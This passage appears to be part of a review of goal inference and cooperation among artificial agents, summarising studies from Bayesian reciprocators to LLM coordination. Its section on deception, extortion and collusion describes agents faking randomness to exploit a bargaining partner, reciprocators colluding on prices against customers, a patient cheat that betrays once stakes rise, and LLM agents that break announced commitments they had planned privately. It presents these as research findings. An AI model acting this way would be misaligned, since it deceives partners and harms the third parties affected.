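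Pairs of order-2 agents did well in these simulations but scored at most 12 in Mu and colleagues' matrix game. The results differ because Mu and colleagues' agents assumed a partner exactly one level below them, while Devaine and colleagues' order-2 agents inferred from their partner's choices whether it was of order 0 or order 1. When two of these agents played together, one came to believe that its partner was of order 0 and the other that its partner was of order 1. Both were wrong, but they could coordinate because they behaved like agents of different orders.

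Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution, with successful types becoming more common. Under pure cooperation, the population settled at about one third order 1 and two thirds order 2. Under pure competition, order 4 took over. The simulation did not penalise deeper reasoning for using more brainpower, so needing less of it does not explain why the lower orders survived.

A different approach uses *active inference*, a theory in which an agent chooses actions it expects will reduce its uncertainty and lead to observations it prefers. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave such an agent separate beliefs about the world and about what its partner believes. The agent plans by imagining its partner's likely action, then its own response, then what each would observe, and repeating this several steps ahead.

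On a grid of nine squares, two agents without theory of mind tried to swap corners, but both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around. In a second task, both agents knew where one apple was, and the agent with theory of mind left that apple to its partner and found another. These were illustrative runs without statistics, and the agent with theory of mind knew its partner's goals in advance. That agent was of order 1 and its partner did not model its reasoning, which is the easiest combination according to the corridor table. Pitliya and colleagues leave pairs in which both agents have theory of mind to future work, and note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

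### Conventions and communication

People who meet in corridors rarely need to reason like this. If both know that everyone keeps left, neither has to predict the other's thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* describes conventions as a way for strangers within a group to coordinate just by conforming. This works if the situation is common enough to have a rule, both people know the rule, and neither gains by breaking it. It fails if one of them comes from a place where people keep right, or if a trolley blocks the left side.

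Talking can settle these cases. If one person says "after you", the other can go ahead without either of them working out the other's order of theory of mind. The listener still has to understand the words and believe them, which is easy when both want the same thing. If both say "after you" at once, they still don't know who should go first, so even a conversation depends on a convention about taking turns.

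Talking also takes time, so watching may be quicker in a kitchen where plans change every few steps. But watching becomes harder as the group grows, and Wang and colleagues expect larger teams to need norms, conventions and hierarchies as well as inference. Deep recursion is most likely to help when strangers cannot talk and no rule covers their choice, and even then a little randomness may work just as well. Programs can also learn conventions by practising together, without inferring anyone's goals, but these conventions may fail with a partner who has learned different ones.

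## Cooperating when interests differ

The cooks in the shared kitchen had to work out each other's plans, but neither gained by refusing to help the other. When interests differ, an agent may know exactly what its partner wants and still do better by refusing to help. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns choosing whether to give up 1 point so that the other gets 3 ("give") or to do nothing ("keep"). If both always give, each gains 2 points for every pair of turns. Bob already knows that Alice's goal is to get points. But he still loses a point by giving, and he gets something back only if Alice later gives too.

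Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran computer tournaments that show what an agent may do with such knowledge. Most of the agents scored each outcome as

own payoff + λ × the other player's payoff

where λ was 1 for altruists, 0 for selfish agents and −1 for spiteful ones. Some of these agents used Bayes' rule to infer the other player's λ from its choices, while the rest assumed that the other player chose at random. The tournaments also included tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Each pair played 100 rounds with new payoffs every round, and types that scored well then became more common.

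When the payoffs could take any form, tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random, because a move that helped the other player in one round might hurt them in the next. The type that took over was selfish. It inferred its partners' λ and used what it learned to play better, purely for its own benefit.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

An altruist cooperates with everyone, including players who give nothing back. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that cares about others only on a condition. The *Bayesian Reciprocator* picks the action that maximises

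own payoff + Σ (player j's payoff × probability that player j is a Bayesian Reciprocator)

where the sum runs over all the other players. Being a Bayesian Reciprocator means having this same reward function, so the agent values those who would value it on the same terms. It considers only the payoffs of the current decision. Its reciprocity comes from its changing beliefs about others, and it does not plan ahead to earn future favours.

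Suppose Bob is a reciprocator. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice is one too, 0.25 that she is an altruist and 0.25 that she is selfish. Everyone does the opposite of what they intend 2.5% of the time. If p is the probability that Alice is a reciprocator, giving is worth 3p − 1 to Bob, so he gives whenever p is above 1/3. Giving is worth 0.5 to him at the start.

If Alice moves first and keeps, she has done what a selfish player would do 97.5% of the time. A reciprocator or an altruist would have kept only by mistake. Bayes' rule gives

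p = (0.5 × 0.025) / (0.5 × 0.025 + 0.25 × 0.025 + 0.25 × 0.975) = 0.05

and Bob stops giving. The table shows the other cases.

| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish | Value to Bob of giving next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gives first | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Keeps first | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.86 |
| Keeps after Bob kept | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
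| Gives after Bob kept | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | −0.86 |

Alice's choice to keep counts against her in the third row but not in the fourth. If Bob has just kept, a reciprocator in Alice's place would think he was probably selfish and would keep too. Bob can recognise this only if he considers what Alice believed about him. To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, Bob assumes that Alice believes what an outsider who had seen the same events would believe. The cooks in Bayesian Delegation made a similar assumption.

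This lets reciprocators recover from accidents. Bob is a reciprocator, so his choice to keep in the fourth row must have been a mistake. Alice keeps in return, but Bob sees that she may well be a reciprocator, so he gives. His gift raises the probability she assigns to his being a reciprocator from 0.05 to 0.50, so she gives again. Two tit-for-tat players would have gone on copying each other's refusals until one of them made another mistake.

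The behavior in the last row is less attractive. If Alice gives even though Bob kept, Bob concludes that she is an altruist and stops giving to her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only the welfare of its own kind.

### Competing with other strategies

To test whether such agents could spread, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten players, which could be reciprocators, altruists or selfish players. A program called the Game Generator created a new decision for each interaction. One player could give up a random amount of its own score to raise another player's score by more, or do nothing, and the number of options varied. After each generation, one player usually copied another player's type, with high scorers more likely to be copied, but occasionally switched to a random type instead.

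Selfish players did best when each pair met only once or twice in private. With three or more meetings, reciprocators became the most common type, and the population's total payoff rose. With nine meetings, they stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. Reciprocators needed more meetings to identify a partner when mistakes were more frequent.

Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair ever met twice, if enough of the other players were watching. Watching is especially useful for identifying altruists, who give even to players known to be selfish. This form of cooperation survived when more than 20% of actions were mistakes, but selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5% of the actions they watched. Everyone sees the same mistaken action, whereas misperception leaves observers with different views of what happened. Because each observer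 still assumes that the others saw the same thing, their beliefs about one another diverge.

The researchers then tested the reciprocator in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The reciprocator faced tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, strategies that always cooperated or always defected, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which changes its move after a bad result. It also faced extortion strategies, which cooperate just often enough to make giving in worthwhile for the other player. Without the reciprocator, cooperation broke down when more than about 10% of actions were mistakes. With it, cooperation survived at two to three times that rate, and the reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. Constant defection still won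 when games were very short or mistakes very frequent.

These results depend on a short list of possible players. The reciprocator's starting beliefs covered exactly the types of player in each tournament and included the true rate at which players made mistakes. Real people and machines are more varied, and the study did not test the agent with people. Two agents might both be willing to reciprocate but weigh others' welfare slightly differently, and the model would have to classify them as the same type or as different types. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues intend the comparison to cover only how an agent values others, so that a taste for different food would not matter, but they leave this complication out of the simulations.

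### Inferring shared rules

People often cooperate with strangers without working out what each one is like, because they expect everyone to follow the same rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed artificial agents that learn such rules by watching others. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own desires while following a shared set of norms, so an agent that passes up an obvious benefit may be complying with a norm.

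Suppose a newcomer sees someone walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's land. In this invented example, a hungry person would take the apples 90% of the time if no rule forbade it, and 10% of the time if one did. If the newcomer starts with a 5% probability that the rule exists, one sighting raises it to 32%, a second to 81% and a third to 97%. The sightings can be of different people, because the newcomer assumes that the rule applies to everyone. The newcomer therefore learns much faster than by inferring each person's private reasons for leaving the apples alone.

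The researchers tested the idea in a simulated world where agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some norms were prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others were obligations, such as requiring agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps when it was more than 30% polluted. The agents planned to collect apples while avoiding violations, and switched to fulfilling an obligation whenever one applied. A learner watched three experienced agents and considered 68 possible norms. It used the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely their actions would be under each norm, treating the norms separately to keep the calculation manageable.

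The experienced agents followed five of the norms. After 300 steps the learner had accepted 83% of these on average, whereas earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it started with a list of candidates that included the right answers and the earlier methods did not. The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. Only 32% of the norms it accepted were among the five, down from 47% a quarter of the way through.

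Some of the extra norms were harmless because they followed from real ones. For example, anyone who must clean the river at 30% pollution must also clean it at 40%. Others arose because the learner misread the cause of the behavior it saw. It inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% polluted because nobody ever did, but this was only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. The learner also gave a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, an average probability of only 0.4, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed.

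Groups that followed the five norms collected more reward and kept more of their apple fields alive than groups without norms. The cleaning duties helped most. Limits on eating apples had less effect, since leaving apples for later also meant eating fewer now.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced agents with newcomers over several generations. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Each role had only two agents, so a newcomer might have just one example to learn from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, and they often abandoned long tasks halfway through. When three agents started with no norms, they converged on shared ones, but many of these served no purpose.

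The agents had a built-in dislike of breaking any norm they believed in, so the study explains how an agent can learn the norms but not why a selfish agent would follow them. Designers can build compliance into their own machines but not into other people's, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that punishment would then matter, both as a reason to comply and as evidence that a norm exists.

### Reading intent at a road junction

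Drivers at a junction want different things, but they all want to avoid a crash, which a wrong guess about another driver's goal can cause. Drivers also react to each other, so one who slows down may be about to turn or may be letting another car through.

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an *inverse game*. It assumes that the drivers are in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each driver's path is the best available given the other's path. Each driver wants to reach a destination with little effort and without getting too close to the other car. The robot then looks for the destination that would make the observed paths an equilibrium.

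Solving a game for every possible destination would take too long on the road. Instead, the researchers trained a neural network on 560 simulated encounters without giving it the drivers' destinations. During training, the network proposed destinations, a game solver computed the resulting paths, and the network adjusted its proposals until these paths matched the recorded ones. Once trained, the network runs without the solver and can draw 1,000 possible destinations from the posterior in about seven milliseconds.

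In the main test, an oncoming car either went straight or turned left across the robot's path. The table shows how often the robot collided with a car that turned left, from a set of 1,500 trials. A trial counted as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's destination.

| How the robot chose its path | Other car reached the junction first | Robot reached it first |
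|---|---|---|
| Allowed for the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Assumed the most probable destination | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Assumed the destination that best fitted the movements, ignoring the prior | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Drew a destination from the prior, ignoring the movements | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Before the other car starts to turn, both destinations fit its movements equally well. A robot that ignores the prior picks one almost arbitrarily, and in the more dangerous case this was hardly better than ignoring the movements. Combining the movements with a good prior produced most of the improvement. Taking the whole posterior into account improved safety by a smaller amount, and also prevented some encounters in which both cars started to enter the junction and then had to brake.

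Visual cues to the other driver's intention helped further. In a more realistic simulator, the researchers coloured left-turning cars blue and all others red, as a stand-in for indicator lights. The robot could then recognise the intention before seeing the car move. In the dangerous case, its collision rate was 0.0%, compared with 1.57% for a robot that saw only movements.

The method can also remain uncertain when a driver's behaviour doesn't reveal their goal. In a motorway test, a driver who wanted to go fast was stuck behind a slower car, and the network kept a wide range of possible values for the driver's desired speed. However, all the drivers in these tests were simulated. They played the game that the robot assumed they were playing, and none of them tried to mislead it. A real driver could leave an indicator on by mistake, or pretend to start a turn to make the other car wait.

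### Deception, extortion and collusion

An agent can use what it infers about others' goals to harm them as well as to cooperate, just as the helper and the hinderer in *Help or Hinder* used the same planner. An agent that knows what someone wants can use that knowledge to make threats and to choose which false impressions to create. A buyer, for example, can pretend to want one item so that the seller will charge less for the one the buyer really wants.

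Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated this kind of deception in a twelve-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offered a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refused, neither got anything. The receiver used Bayes' rule to work out whether the sender made random offers or was a simple bargainer who would raise its offer after a refusal. Refusing a low offer made sense only if the sender was a bargainer, because a random sender's next offer would not depend on the refusal.

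A sender that could predict these inferences pretended to be random. It opened with a generous offer, which a bargainer would almost never make, and then offered very little. A random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers, so the low offers did not change the receiver's mind, and it kept accepting. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to. The receiver had applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its list of possible senders did not include one that reasoned about the receiver's beliefs.

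Alon and colleagues added a defence that the receiver can use without understanding how it is being deceived. The receiver checks whether the offers look typical of any sender type it knows, and whether it is earning about as much as it should. If no known type passes both tests, it refuses every offer from then on. This hurts both players, so a sender that knows about the threat has a reason to avoid triggering it. In the simulations, deceptive senders made larger and more varied offers, and the gap in earnings narrowed. But the strictest settings also led the receiver to reject senders that really were random, which lowered its own earnings.

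An agent that can influence how another agent learns can use that influence to exploit it or to cooperate with it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model to play repeated games against a second model that was also learning. The first model updated itself only after the second had updated several times, so it could learn how its moves changed the other's later behaviour. The result depended on the game's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first model steered the second into a pattern that the first could exploit. In the Stag Hunt, where both gain by cooperating, the same method helped them coordinate.

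*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines *AI collusion* as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which can happen when their interests agree with each other but not with everyone else's. The Bayesian Reciprocator's preference for other reciprocators could lead to this. Suppose, with invented figures, that two shops use reciprocators to set prices. If one program raises a price, it loses 1 point in sales, the other program gains 2 points and customers lose 5. If the first program is sure that the other is a reciprocator and that the customers are not, it gives the other program's gain full weight and the customers' loss none. Raising the price is then worth −1 + 2 − 0 × 5, or 1 point, so the program raises it. An altruist would count the customers' loss in full and leave the price alone. More accurate inference would not prevent the collusion, because the program is already right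 about everyone involved.

### Can reciprocity be faked?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues partly answer the worry about deception. Some theories of cooperation rely on a marker that cooperators share, such as a visible tag, which a cheat can copy. The reciprocator instead judges others by what they do, and the researchers argue that its own behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". A cheat who only looked like a cooperator would reveal itself after defecting a few times.

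This is true of the selfish players in their simulations, who do whatever is best for them in the current round and never try to build a reputation. A selfish agent that plans ahead could do better. In the give-or-keep game, suppose Alice alternates between giving and keeping. Giving raises Bob's estimate of the probability that she is a reciprocator from 0.50 to 0.66, and keeping lowers it back to 0.50. Since his estimate is always above 1/3, Bob gives every time. Over two turns each, Alice gains 5 points and Bob gains 1, whereas honest reciprocation would have earned them 4 each. Bob never detects the pattern because every type he considers can explain her behaviour only as a long run of mistakes, and they all fit it equally badly.

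Bob could catch this cheat by adding alternation to his list. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues similarly let the reciprocator compete with every fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round, and it still did well. An anomaly check like Alon and colleagues' should also work, since half of Alice's moves would have to be mistakes instead of one in forty.

Neither defence works against an agent that cooperates until it has more to gain from betrayal. Suppose Alice gives every time until a decision with much larger stakes comes up, and then keeps. Before that decision she behaves exactly like a reciprocator, so her gifts cannot help Bob tell whether she is a reciprocator or a patient cheat. If he starts out thinking the first is five times as likely, he will still think so after a thousand gifts. None of the competitors in the published simulations could play this way, because the selfish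 players did not plan ahead and the fixed strategies could not remember more than one round.

The reciprocator's generosity and forgiveness make it more vulnerable to such a partner. The more confident it is that someone is also a reciprocator, the more it will give up to benefit them and the more readily it will attribute a refusal to a mistake. If Bob is 99% sure that Alice is a reciprocator and assigns the other 1% to her being selfish, a single refusal lowers his confidence only to 72%. He keeps giving, so Alice can betray him once more before he stops.

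The claim holds in a weaker form, because a patient cheat has to give real help to appear cooperative. If the stakes never change, Bob gains 30 points from ten gifts and misses out on only 3 when the cheat refuses on the last turn, so he still comes out ahead. The danger comes when one decision matters far more than all the earlier ones. Earlier cooperation is then poor evidence of what the agent will do, because a cheat would also have cooperated when the stakes were small.

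Experiments with language models give another reason not to generalise from a good record. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. When all five agents were Claude Opus 4.6, they did what they had announced every time in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. In a game where one player had to sacrifice something for the rest, the same model broke 61.9% of its announcements. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the six games.

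In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had usually stated the deviation in their private plans beforehand. Some deviations were harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, agents based on Llama 4 Maverick mostly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. In the game that called for a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and over 30% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on others to volunteer. A partner therefore could not safely judge these models by their behaviour in a different game, or even in the first round of the same one, although this is not evidence of a long-planned betrayal.

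Other safeguards do not depend on judging a partner's character. Partners can increase the stakes gradually, so that no single betrayal is worth much more than the cooperation it ends. They can also make dealings public, so that a cheat loses future partners as well as the current one, although this fails if the cheat can start again under a new name. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends working on skills and tools that favour honest cooperation over deception, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies what an agent has observed. These would reduce errors in what a reciprocator sees, which it tolerates badly, and would also protect agents that cannot infer anyone's goals.

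## Goal inference with language models

Most of the observers described so far learn only from what others do. People also say what they want, usually in a few words that leave out most of the detail. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can estimate how likely someone with a given goal would be to say a given sentence. It can also suggest possible goals and predict what a person with each goal would do. Or it can name a person's goal directly, without these intermediate steps.

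### Scoring what a person says

CLIPS, the system that solves the plates problem, uses a language model only for the first job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the person plans for both parties, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a piece of the plan to the assistant. For every goal on its list, the program goes through these steps:

1. It works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, using the Boltzmann rule to allow for mistakes.
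2. It runs the plan forward and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching or handing over an object.
3. It forms short commands from these actions, written in a simple code.
4. The language model reads a command, along with a few examples of commands and matching sentences, and gives the probability of the words the person actually used.
5. The program adds up these probabilities over all the commands and multiplies the result by the goal's prior and by the likelihood of the person's own actions.

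The plates example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose the host may be laying the table for a normal dinner for two, three or four people, or serving finger food to three. The figures are invented. The likelihoods of the plates are the same as in the first dinner example, plus a likelihood of 90% if the host is serving finger food. A host laying for a normal dinner asks for "the forks and knives" 30% of the time, and a host serving finger food does so 1% of the time.

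| Possible goal | After the plates only | After the request only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for two | 2% | 33% | 4% |
| Dinner for three | 43% | 33% | 73% |
| Dinner for four | 12% | 33% | 20% |
| Finger food for three | 43% | 1% | 2% |

The plates show how many guests there are, and the request shows what kind of meal is planned. The language model needs no information about the plates because it only compares a command with a sentence. The task is modest, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used small models that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. They preferred these models because they spread their probabilities more widely.

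The program must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence. If the assistant has stood still, an outside observer might conclude that the joint plan does not require its help. An assistant that drew the same conclusion would stay inactive because it had been inactive. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on what the person does and says.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem maze and 25 household problems, including the plates. They also asked 100 people to solve maze problems. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal and how much of the help it chose was right.

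| Method | True goal, maze | Right help, maze | True goal, household | Right help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Follows the instruction literally | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |

In the household problems, CLIPS always chose everything the person needed, though it sometimes chose things they did not need. When a person in one maze needed two red keys but asked for only one, CLIPS fetched both. Its judgements about goals in the maze correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings.

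GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, did little better than guessing at random among the four gems. We can conclude almost nothing about current models from this result, because GPT-4V is long superseded, saw only a still picture of the final scene, and had one attempt at each problem. The researchers did not test it on the plates. Comparing CLIPS with versions that used only one kind of evidence is more informative, because those versions had the same planner and list of goals.

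The tests favour a system that combines evidence, because the researchers wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous without context. CLIPS also checks every goal and plan on its list, which is practical with four gems or a dozen household tasks but not with hundreds. It builds on Sequential Inverse Plan Search, whose method of sampling a few hypotheses could reduce the number of checks.

### Supplying the goals and the predictions

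CLIPS still needs someone to write the list of goals and a model of what each action does. Other hybrids give more of this work to the language model and keep Bayes' rule to combine the results.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of what to infer. Given a description of a scene and a question about someone's mind, a language model proposes the relevant variables and their possible values, then estimates the probabilities that connect them. For Harold, who walked to the locked library on a Sunday, the program might first infer only his goal. If the posterior is too uncertain, it can add his belief about the opening hours, or take earlier events into account, and repeat the calculation.

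A second hybrid, from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), updates its posterior one action at a time. It trains a small language model to estimate how likely each action is under each hypothesis, then uses this model to adjust the estimates of a much larger one. The larger model contributes general knowledge without needing the compute-intensive training. Both hybrids did better than earlier methods on tests made up mostly of questions about a story or video, so the results are evidence of better inference more than of better cooperation.

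*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a hybrid of this kind to a robot arm. A person and the robot stack nine coloured pieces into one structure. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the finished structure must match both pictures.

To infer the person's picture, the language model predicts what the person would do if each candidate were their goal. It then compares these predictions with the person's actual moves, and the robot uses the resulting scores as likelihoods. This is inverse planning with the planner replaced by a language model, which generates some plausible moves. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent also compared a language model's predictions with a partner's moves, but to estimate the partner's order of theory of mind.

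The robot uses an ordinary program, rather than the language model, to check every proposed move. The program makes sure, for example, that a piece has something underneath it, and sends bad proposals back with an explanation of what is wrong.

Five graduate students each built a structure with three versions of the robot: the full system, the same system without an estimate of the person's picture, and one that used reinforcement learning and had practised only with another program.

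| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Average trust (68.6 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the person's goal | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Does not infer it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The relevant comparison is between the first two rows, which differ by about one step. With five people, this could easily be chance. There were also only four candidate pictures, and the robot updated its beliefs twice during a typical task. The average probability it gave the right picture rose with each update, so the inference worked to some extent. But even the robot that did not infer the person's goal could talk with them and react to the structure as it grew, which left little for explicit inference to improve.

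### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A language model can also try to infer what others want without any surrounding calculation. Researchers have mostly tested this with questions about stories, such as where a character will look for an object that someone has moved. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most such tests measure the wrong thing. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to choose a good response. Testing only the literal kind is often enough for people, because a person who expects a partner to turn left will normally use that expectation. They argue that language models do not reliably use their predictions to choose a response.

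Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. After seeing a few rounds of "rock", a model should play "paper" for the rest of the game. They asked each model, in separate prompts, to predict the partner's move and to choose its own. They then calculated how many points per round the model lost compared with perfect play, and how many it would have lost if it had always played the best response to its own predictions.

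| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of results | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Someone who picked moves at random would lose one point per round, so Llama 2 did no better than if it had ignored its partner. Choosing the three moves equally often gives up nearly all the available points against a partner that has played "rock" fifty times in a row, although game theory can justify the strategy because no opponent can exploit it.

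Riemer and colleagues then told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, but it still lost 0.24 points per round. The loss fell to 0.15 when they reminded it to maximise its reward, and to 0.10 when they also removed the payoff table from the prompt. The simple program, which had none of this help, lost 0.08. The model therefore had difficulty using a prediction, especially when the prompt also contained a long history of earlier rounds.

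The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted badly. A test of its predictions would have underestimated how well it played. It played worse against a tit-for-tat partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly but lost 4.79 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

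These models are old, and always playing "rock" is hardly a goal. The main lesson for measurement is that a model can predict well without responding well, and vice versa. Some newer evaluations therefore require models to act. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, describes a 2026 test in which a model must lead other agents to hold particular beliefs through its actions, without talking to them.

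More recent tests still find weaknesses when models have to act for someone. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents arrange meetings and negotiate deals on a user's behalf, which requires some idea of what the other side wants. Frontier models usually finished the task but often accepted a poor time or a bad deal, and telling them to act in the user's best interest helped only partly. *Mind or Message?* (2026) audits language models that negotiate over several issues at once and finds that they can sound fluent while failing to infer the partner's hidden state. Not all of these tests separate inferring goals from acting on them, so a bad deal could result from misjudging the other side or from judging it correctly and then giving way.

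### When to abandon a plan

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, study one way that agents fail to act on their predictions. Language model agents often choose a task that takes many steps, such as washing plates, and carry it through. If a partner switches to the same task partway through, the agent may notice but keep washing. Goel and colleagues call this the *belief-action gap* and measure it as the share of decisions in which an agent has correctly identified its partner's task but chooses or continues one that does not complement it.

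BayesBeliefAgent plans with a language model but tracks the partner with a separate program. The program has a list of *skills*, which are short tasks such as chopping, plating or washing. It bases the prior probability of each skill on how often the partner seems to have completed that skill earlier in the game, adding one to every count so that no skill starts at zero. It then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as the partner moves.

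The agent does not know how its partner moves when performing a given skill, so it substitutes its own way of moving. For washing plates, for example, it uses the steps it would take itself.

To decide whether to interrupt its own task, the agent checks how well its current best guess explains the partner's latest movements. It makes this check before updating the guess. Otherwise the guess might shift to a skill that explains the movements perfectly, and the surprise would disappear. It calls the language model for a new plan only if all these conditions hold:

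- the movements were very unlikely under the current guess
- the guess has stayed the same over several recent updates
- the guess had a high enough probability
- the agent is in the middle of a task
- it has not replanned very recently

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent gives washing a probability of 90% and plating and chopping 5% each. The partner then takes two steps towards the chopping board. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if the partner means to chop and 0.1 otherwise. The agent interrupts its task if it was at least 60% sure of its guess and the movements have a probability below 0.05 under that guess.

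| Steps seen | Washing | Plating | Chopping | Probability of the steps if washing | Interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% | – | No |
| One | 67% | 4% | 30% | 0.1 | No |
| Two | 22% | 1% | 77% | 0.01 | Yes |

One odd step could just be the partner walking around something, so the agent continues its task. After the second odd step, the agent stops, and the language model receives the new probabilities and picks another task.

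Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent in three Overcooked kitchens with twelve programmed partners. One group of partners preferred plating and washing, another chopping and potting, and the third fetching ingredients. The comparison agent, ProAgent, also plans with a language model but does not revise its beliefs about its partner during a task. In the open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill about equally well, 79% and 78% of the time. But the belief-action gap was 20% for BayesBeliefAgent and 41% for ProAgent, and BayesBeliefAgent's average reward was about twice as high with two of the three groups.

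They also switched off parts of the system. With the partners that preferred plating and washing in the open kitchen, the agent scored 1,080 when it did not use its beliefs. It scored 1,190 when the language model received the beliefs as text, 1,405 when the beliefs only triggered interruptions, and 1,533 when it used them in both ways. Scores varied by more than 400 from game to game, so the differences between successive versions are uncertain, but the four versions ranked in the same order with the partners that fetched ingredients.

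The agent might have done better simply because it replanned more often. To test this, Goel and colleagues built versions that replanned every ten steps, whenever the partner finished a skill or held a relevant item, or whenever a second language model advised it to. The table gives the average reward and then the number of times the agent replanned per game.

| Kitchen and partners' preference | BayesBeliefAgent | Every ten steps | After partner's events | On a model's advice |
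|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 / 2 | 1,490 / 43 | 1,510 / 169 | 1,480 / 119 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 / 3 | 1,395 / 51 | 1,370 / 115 | 1,400 / 98 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 / 2 | 515 / 15 | 304 / 50 | 403 / 34 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 / 9 | 416 / 53 | 455 / 111 | 558 / 103 |
| Forced coordination, plating and washing | 14 / 0.5 | 12 / 78 | 16 / 8 | 11 / 92 |

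Agents that replanned a hundred times or more per game earned about the same reward as agents that used Bayesian tracking. Bayesian tracking is therefore useful mainly because it needs far fewer calls to the language model, which matters when an agent has to keep up with a partner in real time.

The method helped little in some settings. With partners that preferred chopping and potting, replanning every ten steps scored higher in the open kitchen, and ProAgent did about as well. In the "forced coordination" kitchen, where the cooks depend heavily on each other, every language model agent scored close to zero. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the planner, since knowing what a partner is doing doesn't help an agent that cannot work out a good response. In eight of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, the best agent trained by reinforcement learning beat every language model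 agent. The exception was the open kitchen with partners that preferred fetching ingredients, where BayesBeliefAgent did best.

The program relies on a handwritten list of skills and was not tested with people. It also tracks only what a partner is currently doing, a much narrower task than inferring what the partner ultimately wants.

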